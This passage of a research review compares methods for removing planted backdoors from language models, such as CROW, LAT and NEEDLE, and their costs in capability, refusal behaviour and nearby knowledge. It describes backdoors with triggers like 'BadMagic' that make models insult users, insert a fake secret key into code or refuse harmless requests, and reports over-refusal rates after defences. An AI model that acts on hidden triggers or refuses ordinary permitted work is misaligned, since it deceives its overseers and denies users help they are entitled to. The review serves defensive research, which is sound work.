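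All five models have an MMLU score of exactly 46.4% before treatment, which is unlikely for models trained separately. Sheshadri and colleagues may have measured the starting score once and used it for all five. This makes the loss from the original backdoored model less certain, but it doesn't affect the comparison with DPO alone, because those scores vary.

MMLU was the only test of ability in the backdoor experiment. The nearest evidence of LAT's effect on written answers comes from the same researchers' jailbreak defenses, which they applied to models with no planted behavior. On Llama-2-7B-chat, adding LAT to another form of adversarial training lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative loss of about 6%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.829 after refusal training with the full set of adversaries and 0.836 after refusal training alone, a difference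 well within the error. That model's MMLU score fell more, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

On Llama-3, untargeted LAT did less damage to general ability than targeted LAT but more than refusal training alone. That would put its MMLU loss between zero and 2.6 points. This was a jailbreak defense in a model with no backdoor, so it is weak evidence of how much ability a backdoored model would lose under untargeted LAT.

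### CROW in its developers' own tests

Min and colleagues tested CROW on models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They planted ten backdoors in each of three models, five that make the model insult the user and five that make it refuse harmless requests. In two coding models, they planted a backdoor that inserts a stray command into Python code. To measure ability, they had GPT-4o-mini grade the first answer to each MT-Bench question from 0 to 10.

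They also fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way on the same 100 clean examples that CROW used, so CROW's effect can be separated from that of the examples. Where there were five backdoors, the table gives the average.

| Model and planted behavior | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench, fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 | 10.2% | 0.5% |
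| Llama-2-13B, insults | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 | 78.4% | 1.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B, stray command | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, stray command | 3.18 | 4.83 | 4.53 | 9.9% | 3.0% |

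Min and colleagues conclude that CROW keeps MT-Bench scores level with the untreated models or raises them. This holds in five of the eight rows. In all five, planting the backdoor had evidently damaged the model, since ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples raised its score by 1.6 to 2.8 points. One of the Llama-2-7B models backdoored to produce insults scored 1.00 before treatment, so it was barely usable even without its trigger. CROW repaired some of this damage, but less than fine-tuning did.

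Planting the refusal backdoors did much less damage, so CROW's own effect is easier to see in those models. CROW lowered MT-Bench by 0.2 points in Llama-2-7B, 0.4 in Llama-2-13B and 0.6 in Mistral-7B, or between 5% and 12% of the original score. Models treated with CROW scored lower than those given ordinary fine-tuning in every row of the table.

Fine-tuning mostly failed to remove the refusal backdoors, so its higher scores there are little reason to prefer it to CROW. They are a better reason for some of the insult backdoors, which fine-tuning did remove. In Llama-2-7B, for example, both treatments reduced the ASR of the "Current year: 2024" backdoor to zero, but the model scored 5.38 after fine-tuning and only 3.68 after CROW. That backdoor was weak, with an ASR of just 5% before treatment. Still, a defender who used CROW without trying fine-tuning first would have lost 1.7 points with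 no further reduction in ASR.

Some of the lost ability seems to come from CROW's adversarial nudges to the input embeddings. When Min and colleagues left them out on three insult backdoors in Llama-2-7B, MT-Bench scores were between 4.15 and 4.24, compared with 3.69 to 3.80 for the full method, and ASR was at most 3.2%. On the refusal backdoors, the nudges made no consistent difference to MT-Bench scores but made removal much more effective. Without them, the ASR of one refusal backdoor was 49%, compared with 20% for full CROW.

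### Five defenses on the same backdoored models

Losses of general ability reported in separate papers are hard to compare because the models, backdoors and tests differ. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a comparison of five defenses on the same backdoored models. They planted the same six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, each in a fresh copy of the model. Each backdoor paired one of three behaviors (insulting the user, refusing harmless requests or putting a fake secret key in code) with one of two triggers (the word "BadMagic" or a sentence giving the year).

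Three of the defenses train on 100 clean examples from Alpaca. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the examples as they are. Overwrite SFT (OSFT) adds the trigger to each prompt but keeps the clean answer, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. CROW adds its consistency loss. BD-VAX suppresses suspect components, then repairs the model with a larger set of clean examples.

The fifth defense is NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, which deletes the backdoor's direction from the weights while protecting refusal. It finds that direction by comparing the model's activations with and without the trigger, and by default edits only the middle and later layers.

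These are the average results for the six Gemma models. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, like MMLU. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the sentence that best continues a passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions.

| Gemma-3-4B-IT, average of six backdoors | Before | SFT | OSFT | CROW | BD-VAX | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 99.5% | 69.3% | 29.4% | 5.0% | 37.6% | 1.7% |
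| HellaSwag | 72.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.8% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 53.7% | 51.3% |
| MMLU | 57.0% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 55.2% | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 68.3% | 65.2% | 64.8% | 46.3% | 65.0% | 67.6% |
| IFEval | 71.2% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 43.1% | 73.6% | 70.9% |

CROW was the only defense besides NEEDLE that removed the backdoors reliably, and it did by far the most damage to general ability. Kim and colleagues report an average relative loss of 14.8% over the five tests, but scores on the three multiple-choice tests barely changed, while GSM8K fell by about a third and IFEval by about two fifths. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing would change the average by less than one point, because nearly all of the loss is on tests where guessing doesn't help.

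CROW's results weaken the case that LAT removes backdoors with little loss of general ability. The LAT backdoor experiment measured ability only with MMLU, and MMLU hardly reflected the damage that CROW did. In the Gemma model that insults the user when "BadMagic" appears in the prompt, CROW lowered MMLU by only 0.4 points, less than LAT did in any of the five competition models, but it lowered GSM8K by 19 points and IFEval by 11. LAT may well do less damage than CROW, since its retention term covers a large set of helpful conversations, but a small loss on MMLU isn't enough to show that.

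Coding tests suggest that formatting doesn't fully explain CROW's losses on GSM8K and IFEval. Kim and colleagues ran two tests, HumanEval and MBPP, on the models with the secret-key backdoor. Both check whether the model's code works by running it. After CROW, the Gemma models scored 8 to 11 points lower on HumanEval and 5 to 7 points lower on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so its scores are noisy. For example, one Qwen model gained almost 7 points after NEEDLE, which has no obvious way of making a model better at coding. But CROW lowered both scores in all four models with this backdoor, which is unlikely to be noise.

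Some of the damage may come from CROW's higher learning rate rather than its latent-space loss. The rate was five times the one Kim and colleagues used for SFT, and they did not run SFT at the higher rate.

### Paying for removal without getting it

CROW did much worse on Qwen, where it left an average ASR of 63%. The average is misleading because CROW reduced the ASR of the two insult backdoors to 10.5% and 0.5%, while the other four stayed at 87% or higher. For the two refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues used a weaker consistency loss than Min and colleagues recommend, which may be part of the reason.

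CROW reduced relative capability by an average of 4.5% on Qwen, compared with 14.8% on Gemma, but a good part of the Qwen loss came without removing the backdoor. In the two Qwen models with the secret-key backdoor, CROW lowered IFEval by 14 and 19 points, and the models still inserted the key in 95.5% and 87% of triggered answers. A loss of ability is therefore not a reliable sign that the treatment is working.

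On average, SFT raised capability scores by 0.8% on Gemma and 2.0% on Qwen. But it lowered the ASR substantially only for the insult backdoors, to between 0% and 22.5%. In all eight of the other models, the ASR stayed at 92% or higher.

Some of the apparent gain comes from repairing damage done by planting the backdoor. Before treatment, the Qwen models with the insult backdoor averaged 64% over the five tests, while the other Qwen models averaged 69% to 71%. Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor with 1,000 training examples, half of them poisoned, and used larger and cleaner sets for the other two behaviors. The smaller set probably did more damage. SFT then raised the scores of the two insult models by 2.5 and 3.6 points but raised those of the other four by less than half a point on average. Without scores for Qwen before planting, we can't tell how much of the original ability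 came back.

The average for SFT also hides some losses. In the two Gemma models with the secret-key backdoor, SFT lowered GSM8K scores by 9 and 7 points but failed to remove the backdoor, leaving ASR at 98% and 95%. Alpaca's answers tend to be short, so training on them may have taught the models to skip their working.

A defender who knows the trigger can use OSFT, which reduced the ASR of all eight insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, again without any average loss of capability. It failed on the secret-key backdoor, leaving an ASR of 84% or more in all four models. That backdoor appears only when the user asks for code, and presumably few of the 100 Alpaca prompts ask for it. If that is why OSFT failed, a hundred triggered coding requests with clean answers might have worked, and would be the first thing to try.

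NEEDLE needs the same knowledge of the trigger as OSFT, but it worked on a wider range of backdoors. After removal, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, and relative capability fell by 0.5% and 0.7%, respectively. NEEDLE removed the secret-key backdoor completely from all four models. It did worst on the refusal backdoors in Qwen, leaving ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5%, because the directions it protects overlap with the backdoor when the planted behavior is a refusal.

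### A small shift in probabilities can hide a large loss

NEEDLE also changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts much less than the other defenses. The average KL divergence from the backdoored model was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the others. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that NEEDLE does little unintended damage, and the benchmark scores support this.

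For CROW, however, the two measures point in opposite directions. These are its results for the Gemma models with the "BadMagic" trigger:

| Planted behavior | KL divergence | Average score before | Average score after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.97 | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Refusals | 0.33 | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Secret key in code | 0.16 | 66.1% | 54.0% |

The model with by far the largest divergence lost the least ability. One reason is that Kim and colleagues measured divergence on coding prompts for the secret-key backdoor and on general instructions for the others. CROW apparently changed the Gemma model's coding answers relatively little while seriously harming its math and instruction following. Another reason is that the insult model was already damaged, and repairing that damage also increases divergence. Low divergence is therefore evidence of little harm only on the kind of prompt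 used to measure it.

### Larger models and fully trained backdoors

Almost all of these results come from small models, with backdoors that Kim and colleagues planted by training LoRA adapters. To see whether NEEDLE works more widely, they planted the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger in three more models. They used an adapter again for Gemma-3-12B-IT, which has 12 billion parameters, but updated all of the language model's weights for the four-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models.

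| Model | ASR before | ASR after NEEDLE | Relative capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT, adapter | 100% | 0.5% | −0.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, all weights | 100% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, all weights | 100% | 2.0% | −1.3% |

Scores all stayed the same or rose slightly, which is encouraging for NEEDLE, but the test is narrow. The insult backdoor is easy to remove, since even SFT mostly removed it from the smaller models. Kim and colleagues also used an extra 1,500 ordinary examples when planting these three backdoors, so the models may have been in better condition to start with. More importantly for latent-space training, they did not run CROW or any other defense on these models, so the comparison can't show whether CROW reduces general ability more or less in larger models.

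The comparison also leaves out most of the methods that would interest someone defending against an unknown trigger. Kim and colleagues did not test LAT, representation rerouting or BEEAR, so CROW is the only latent-space training method in it. They also gave their own method, NEEDLE, an advantage by providing it with the trigger, which CROW, SFT and BD-VAX did not have. NEEDLE's results show that a backdoor can be separated from general ability fairly cleanly once someone has found it, but not that a method can do this without the trigger.

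### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it can. The defender plants a second backdoor in the model, with a trigger they choose, and then removes it by fine-tuning on prompts that contain the new trigger, paired with good answers. If the two backdoors work through the same internal mechanisms, removing the known one should also weaken the unknown one.

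To check whether backdoors share mechanisms, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changes the model's activations at the last token of a prompt, averaged over 50 prompts. For two triggers of the same kind, such as two nonsense strings, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean writing style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. They acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar answers.

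They tested the method mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with backdoors that make the models comply with harmful requests. They report that it greatly reduced the attack success rate of the unknown backdoors while preserving MT-Bench scores, and that it did better than existing defenses on both measures. The training uses only text, with no loss on activations. Along with the OSFT results, this suggests that SFT fails because training on clean prompts barely affects the backdoor, and not because removing a backdoor through fine-tuning necessarily reduces general ability.

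The result from Iwahana and colleagues is weaker evidence about lost ability than the comparison by Kim and colleagues. Iwahana and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they measured general ability with MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades open-ended answers and could easily miss some of the errors that GSM8K and IFEval are designed to catch. Planting a second backdoor can also weaken a model's refusals in general, because it involves training on harmful answers. To prevent that, they mixed in examples of the model refusing harmful requests. The defender doesn't need to know the original trigger, but does need to know what kind of behavior it produces in order to plant a second backdoor that does the same thing.

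## Do treated models refuse too much, or too little?

Treated models refuse too much in some experiments and too little in others. Latent-space jailbreak defenses made ordinary models refuse harmless requests slightly more often, by at most four percentage points. When Kim and colleagues used CROW on 12 backdoored models, 10 of them answered harmful requests more often.

### How researchers count refusals

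WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, can be used to estimate roughly how often a model refuses everyday requests. Few of those requests are close to a forbidden subject, so even a badly overcautious model may refuse only a small share of them. XSTest and OR-Bench are harder tests because their harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *DDOR* (2026), a study of over-refusal in ordinary models, reports that XSTest prompts average about 8 words and OR-Bench prompts about 18.

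Difficulty also varies a lot within OR-Bench. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compared the activations its prompts produce in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with those produced by plainly harmless and plainly harmful prompts. The general set of 80,000 prompts, which models rarely refuse, lay close to the harmless prompts, while the hard set of about 1,000 lay closer to the harmful ones. A method that changes the activations of harmful text is most likely to affect prompts like those in the hard set by mistake, so a low refusal rate on the general set would be weak evidence that the method is safe to use.

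Most researchers then search the answers for stock refusal phrases. This misses evasive answers and can also count good answers as refusals. The list that Kim and colleagues use for their refusal backdoors includes "sorry" and "will not", so a well-written letter of apology would count as a refusal.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends string matching by citing a 2025 comparison by Cao and colleagues, in which it agreed closely with three human annotators on XSTest. The alternative tested, LlamaGuard-3, did worse. It classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it usually understated over-refusal because a polite refusal is safe text. But string matching's agreement with human annotators probably depends on models refusing in the usual words. A rerouted model may respond to a harmless request with meaningless text, which doesn't help the user but contains no refusal phrase to match.

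### Rerouting as a jailbreak defense

In 2024, Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 English, non-toxic WildChat requests. These are their results for two models with no planted behavior. Attack success is the average over nine attacks and plain harmful requests.

| | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat refusals | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
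| Attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| MMLU | 59.1% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 65.0% |
| HellaSwag | 84.8% | 82.6% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
| GSM8K | 42.9% | 44.1% | 78.6% | 78.5% |

In Mistral, refusals rose from 10 to 17, which could be chance. In Llama-3, they rose from 11 to 31, which is very unlikely to be chance. After rerouting, Llama-3 refused about one in 16 harmless requests, up from one in 45.

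The refusal counts before and after rerouting aren't quite comparable. Zou and colleagues checked the original models' answers only for refusal phrases. Because rerouting can produce meaningless text, they also checked the rerouted models' answers for high perplexity, which means that the text is improbable under a language model. If this second check sometimes flags a good answer, such as a long table of figures, it inflates only the rerouted models' count.

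The retain set also included XSTest, so the training discouraged changes in how the model handles harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This was a sensible precaution, but it means XSTest is not a fair test of the result. A developer who reroutes a model without such data might see more over-refusal than these figures suggest.

Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests, and that an adversarially trained version of Mistral refused 10.6%. These comparisons give context for the rates but are weak evidence of the effect of rerouting, because Claude is a different model and that version of Mistral started from different fine-tuning.

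General ability held up well. Zou and colleagues describe the loss as less than 1%. That is true of MT-Bench and of the average over six other tests, but HellaSwag scores fell by about two points in both models. Scores on GSM8K, one of the tests where CROW hurt Gemma most, hardly changed in Llama-3 and rose slightly in Mistral. Training on activations therefore does not always cause large losses in math, though rerouting has not yet been tested this way on a backdoored model.

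Leaving the examples of refusal out of Llama-3's retain set lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score. Without those examples, training no longer preserves the activations behind ordinary refusals, so the model may replace some refusals with meaningless text. The attack counts as a failure whether the model refuses or produces meaningless text. Zou and colleagues don't report a WildChat refusal rate for this version or for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines rerouting with other controls on activations, so it's unclear whether either refused more harmless requests. Cygnet had an attack success rate of 0.8% and an MT-Bench score of 8.21, higher than the original model's, but testing for over-refusal is most important for models that resist attacks this well.

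A developer could also monitor the model without changing it. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognize harmful content in the activations and replace the answer with a refusal. They set the probes' thresholds so that false alarms on WildChat roughly matched the rerouted models' refusals. On five kinds of harmful prompt, the better probe left an average attack success rate of 14.3% in Mistral and 6.8% in Llama-3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for rerouting. At similar rates of over-refusal, rerouting was more robust, but not by much. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the attackers didn't try to evade them.

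### LAT as a jailbreak defense

Sheshadri and colleagues also used ordinary models in their jailbreak experiment. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they compared refusal training alone with refusal training under perturbations of both the input embeddings and the later activations. The last column is the success rate of an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer for it.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | MT-Bench, out of 1 | Complied with harmless requests | Attack success |
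|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.8% | 0.839 | 100% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 0.836 | 100% | 13.5% |
| Refusal training with LAT | 61.3% | 0.829 | 99.8% | 6.8% |

On this evidence, LAT caused almost no over-refusal. But the untreated model complied with all the harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written, so presumably few were borderline. Results on XSTest or the hard part of OR-Bench might be quite different.

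Llama-2-7B-chat was more cautious to begin with and complied with 97.6% of the requests. Compliance was 93.6% after refusal training alone, 94.4% when the researchers added perturbations of the input embeddings, and 96.2% when they also added LAT. These are averages of three runs with standard errors of 1.6 to 3.5 points, so the differences could easily be noise and don't establish that LAT reduces over-refusal. On MMLU, the untreated model scored 46.4% and the version with perturbed embeddings but no LAT scored 44.8%. The LAT version did better than the latter on MMLU but worse on MT-Bench.

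### Proposed fixes

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) describes a jailbreak defense with two steps. The first trains the model against an attack that removes refusal-related features from the model's activations. The second adjusts the activations while the model is answering requests, to correct for excessive caution. Including the second step suggests that the researchers saw enough over-refusal after the first to be concerned.

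*DDOR* changes the prompt instead, so it can work on a model whose weights are private. It searches for the fragment of a harmless prompt that sets off the refusal and rewrites only that part. On OR-Bench, each model then answered between 40% and 62% of the prompts it had refused. Rewriting the whole prompt worked more often but usually changed its meaning more. *DDOR* tested ordinary models such as GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B. The method might also help a rerouted model if a single word makes a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful text, but that remains to be tested.

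### Over-refusal after backdoor removal

None of these figures measures whether removing a backdoor makes a model refuse too much. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't count refusals in their backdoored models, and no later study appears to have measured over-refusal after removing a backdoor with LAT or rerouting. Independent tests of rerouting are hard to find even for ordinary models.

The only measurement for CROW is indirect. Kim and colleagues sent each of their models 200 prompts without the trigger and counted how often the planted behavior appeared anyway. For the four models with a refusal backdoor, this meant counting refusals of ordinary requests. These models refused 1.0% to 2.5% of the prompts before treatment and 0% to 1.0% after CROW, so CROW didn't make them noticeably more likely to refuse such requests. But a model could pass this test and still refuse harmless requests that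 sound dangerous.

### Why deleting a backdoor can weaken refusal

There is much better evidence for the opposite harm in backdoored models. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found between backdoor and refusal directions is a property of the backdoored models themselves, so any method that changes the same activations could be affected by it.

To find the main refusal direction, they took a model's average activations when it refuses harmful requests and subtracted its average activations when it complies. They then added three more directions that captured as much as possible of the remaining variation among 100 pairs of refused and answered requests. If *b* is the backdoor direction and *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the refusal directions, all of length 1 and with the *r*'s at right angles to one another, the overlap is:

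*c* = √[ (*b*·*r*₁)² + (*b*·*r*₂)² + (*b*·*r*₃)² + (*b*·*r*₄)² ]

This is the cosine between *b* and the nearest direction that combines the four. With only the first term, it is the absolute value of the cosine between *b* and the main refusal direction. The table gives averages over the layers that NEEDLE edits.

| Planted behavior | Gemma, one direction | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, four directions |
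|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusals | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Adding directions can never lower the overlap, so we should expect some increase when we go from one direction to four. But in a space of a few thousand dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.04 with four others. The insult backdoor in Gemma looks clearly related to refusal when we check all four directions, even though it looks almost unrelated when we check only the main one.

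The extra directions also affect refusal. Kim and colleagues reran 128 harmful requests that the Gemma model with the insult backdoor had refused, deleting different directions from its activations. The model refused 95% of them with nothing deleted, 48% with the main direction deleted, 27% with the other three deleted, and 18% with all four deleted. Deleting equally large random components also lowered the refusal rate, but never below 56%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) likewise found no single direction in GPT-OSS-20B whose removal stopped the model from refusing while leaving its answers coherent.

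The simplest way to remove a backdoor, which leaves the model's refusal directions unprotected, is risky because it can make the model give more harmful responses. In the Gemma model that insults the user when "BadMagic" appears, the share of harmful responses rose by 14.0 percentage points with no protection, 11.6 with the main refusal direction protected, and 5.8 with all four protected, which is NEEDLE's default. In the corresponding Qwen model, it rose by 12.8 points with no protection and 4.0 with NEEDLE.

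NEEDLE protects refusal by changing the weights only along *u*, the part of *b* that lies outside the four refusal directions. If *W* is a matrix of weights that writes to the activations, the edit is:

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

The edited matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction, because *b*·*u* equals ‖*u*‖² and multiplying the matrix by *b*ᵀ therefore gives zero. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged, because *u* is at right angles to all of them. Since ‖*u*‖² is 1 − *c*², the edit is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as large as plain deletion. That is 1.09 times for an overlap of 0.40 but almost twice for 0.86, and no such edit exists if the overlap is complete. NEEDLE makes a second, smaller correction at each layer, because edits to earlier layers change the activations that reach later ones.

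### How much refusal the defenses removed

These are the percentages of responses from Kim and colleagues' Gemma models that a classifier judged harmful. SFT is fine-tuning without the trigger, and OSFT is fine-tuning with it.

| Planted behavior and trigger | Before | SFT | OSFT | CROW | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, "BadMagic" | 47.5% | 38.9% | 47.9% | 51.4% | 53.4% |
| Insults, year | 64.3% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 51.4% | 67.3% |
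| Refusals, "BadMagic" | 6.8% | 14.6% | 18.7% | 42.1% | 15.9% |
| Refusals, year | 4.4% | 9.4% | 23.2% | 38.5% | 8.7% |
| Secret key, "BadMagic" | 23.1% | 37.9% | 36.3% | 54.3% | 24.0% |
| Secret key, year | 23.4% | 35.4% | 35.8% | 50.5% | 23.9% |

CROW raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points across six models, with changes ranging from a 13-point fall to a 35-point rise. The changes differed mostly because the models started at different rates. After CROW, all six gave harmful responses to between 38% and 54% of the prompts. The insult models already gave harmful responses fairly often, probably because the data used to plant the insults contained no refusals of harmful requests, so CROW had less refusal left to remove.

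The models with the secret-key backdoor are the most informative, because the planted behavior is unrelated to hostility or refusal. CROW raised their harmful responses by 31 and 27 points. SFT on the same examples raised them by 15 and 12 points, so a little under half of CROW's effect may come from training on ordinary instructions. CROW's consistency loss or its higher learning rate must account for the rest.

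Overlap with refusal directions probably isn't the main reason for CROW's effect on these two models. Their backdoor direction had the smallest overlap of the three in Gemma, at 0.19, yet CROW damaged refusal far more in these models than in the insult models. NEEDLE, which removed this backdoor completely, raised harmful responses by less than one point. CROW seems to have weakened refusal as part of broader damage that also affected math and instruction following.

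In Qwen, CROW raised harmful responses by an average of 3.6 points. This average is again misleading, because it includes a fall of 21.5 points in one insult model. Harmful responses rose by 3 to 13 points in the other five models, and in four of those CROW had left the backdoor almost intact.

LAT may do better here, since its training explicitly rewards harmless answers. Sheshadri and colleagues measured higher safety scores without the trigger, which at least suggests that LAT didn't make their models more willing to help with harmful requests.

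### When the planted behavior is itself a refusal

Planted refusals are the hardest backdoors to remove without side effects, because the model should keep its real refusals, and both kinds involve much the same activations.

Even finding the backdoor direction is difficult. The usual approach compares triggered answers with ordinary ones, but here only the triggered answers are refusals, so the difference largely measures refusal in general. Kim and colleagues avoided this by running the same ordinary answer through the model twice, once after the prompt with the trigger and once after the prompt without it, so any difference in activations must come from the trigger. In Gemma, the resulting signal was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than for the insult backdoor.

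NEEDLE's results on the four refusal models suggest a trade-off:

| Model and trigger | Planted refusals left after NEEDLE | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "BadMagic" | 0% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma, year | 6.5% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen, "BadMagic" | 11.5% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen, year | 15.5% | 1.7 points |

Models lost more of their real refusals when NEEDLE removed the planted ones more completely. Four models from two families are too few to establish a rule, but OSFT fits the pattern. It left only 0.5% of the planted refusals in each model and raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points.

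The rise after OSFT may mostly reflect the loss of extra caution that came with the planted behavior. To stop the planted refusals from spreading, Kim and colleagues added examples that included 500 harmful requests with proper refusals, which probably made the models safer than they were originally. After OSFT, the models gave harmful responses to 19% to 23% of the prompts, about the same as the untreated models with the secret-key backdoor. CROW raised the rate in Gemma much further, to about 40%.

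Rerouting would conflict more directly with a backdoor whose planted output is a refusal, because its forget set and retain set would both have to contain refusals. The two sets would differ mainly in their prompts, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't write the prompts for the forget set.

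## What happens to harmless knowledge close to what was removed?

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model often damages harmless knowledge close to it, even if scores on broad tests hardly change. This happens because harmless and hazardous questions about the same subject share words and facts and produce similar activations, so training that changes the model's response to one tends to change its response to the other.

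The evidence comes from studies that removed knowledge rather than planted behaviors, mostly from ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters. Only some of the methods act on activations.

### An early test with invented authors

In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues built TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The remaining authors are close neighbors of the forgotten ones, since the model learned about all of them together, from the same kind of answers. Because the authors are invented, no model could have read about them before fine-tuning, so a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors shows what perfect removal would look like.

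TOFU's usefulness score combines questions about the remaining authors and the real world. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare four text-based methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. Gradient ascent made the model much less useful as training went on, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this. When gradient ascent was combined with ordinary training on retained text, the model forgot poorly. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected answers in a form of preference training, did much better than the other three.

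### Failures that broad tests missed

TOFU uses the same questions for every model, so it can't reveal damage that those questions don't cover. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for such damage. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the forget set doesn't answer, and that the original model answers well but the treated model answers badly.

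To find gaps in harmless knowledge close to what was removed, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, if the forget set explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and those that scored 1 were usually incomplete or gibberish.

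| Method and model | Nearby questions, before | Nearby questions, after | Nearby answers scoring 1, after | MT-Bench, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 7.85 | 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.26, 6.96 | 58.5%, 57.4% |
| LLMU, Mistral-7B | 7.26 | 3.45 | 38.5% | 6.70, 5.08 | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| GAKL, Mistral-7B | 7.26 | 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.70, 5.49 | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPOGD, Mistral-7B | 7.26 | 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.70, 6.04 | 53.5%, 53.6% |

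RMU, the only latent-space method in the table, pushes activations on the text to be forgotten toward a random direction. It was used to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, while LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD were used to remove harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers, GAKL adds a KL penalty to gradient ascent, and NPOGD adds training on retained text to NPO.

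After RMU, 48 of the 105 nearby questions received the lowest score, although MT-Bench fell by only 0.3 points and MMLU by 1.1. The three text-based methods noticeably lowered MT-Bench scores, but MMLU scores again fell only slightly.

The result for RMU may understate the damage to harmless knowledge. Ko and colleagues began with 1,000 candidate questions and discarded all but 105, probably because the forget set came from biomedical papers, which contain enough ordinary biology to answer many of the others. They defined those answers as knowledge the model was supposed to forget, so the result doesn't count their loss as damage, even though it would matter to a biology student.

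They also searched for failures farther from the target. They used reinforcement learning to train a Llama-2-7B model to write questions that the treated model would answer badly, and kept only questions that had earned the maximum reward. After RMU, 74 of the 75 questions in the final set (98.7%) scored 1. Because these questions were selected for making the model fail, the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such a failure.

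After RMU, the questions the model failed were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research. When asked how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry, it produced disconnected words. After the text-based methods, the failures extended to cooking, folklore and how to catch a butterfly. RMU's damage therefore seems to have been more local, although the forget sets also differed.

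When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, its answers to nearby questions recovered almost completely, but harmful answers came back on 10% of the forget prompts. With a KL penalty in place of ordinary fine-tuning, they came back on 90%. The researchers then ran removal three more times, each time adding newly found failures to the retain set. The harmful answers did not return, but the score on nearby questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7. Much of this variation could be chance, since three runs of LLMU on all the model's weights, differing only in their random seeds, averaged 5.2 with a standard deviation of about 2.

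### How far the damage spreads

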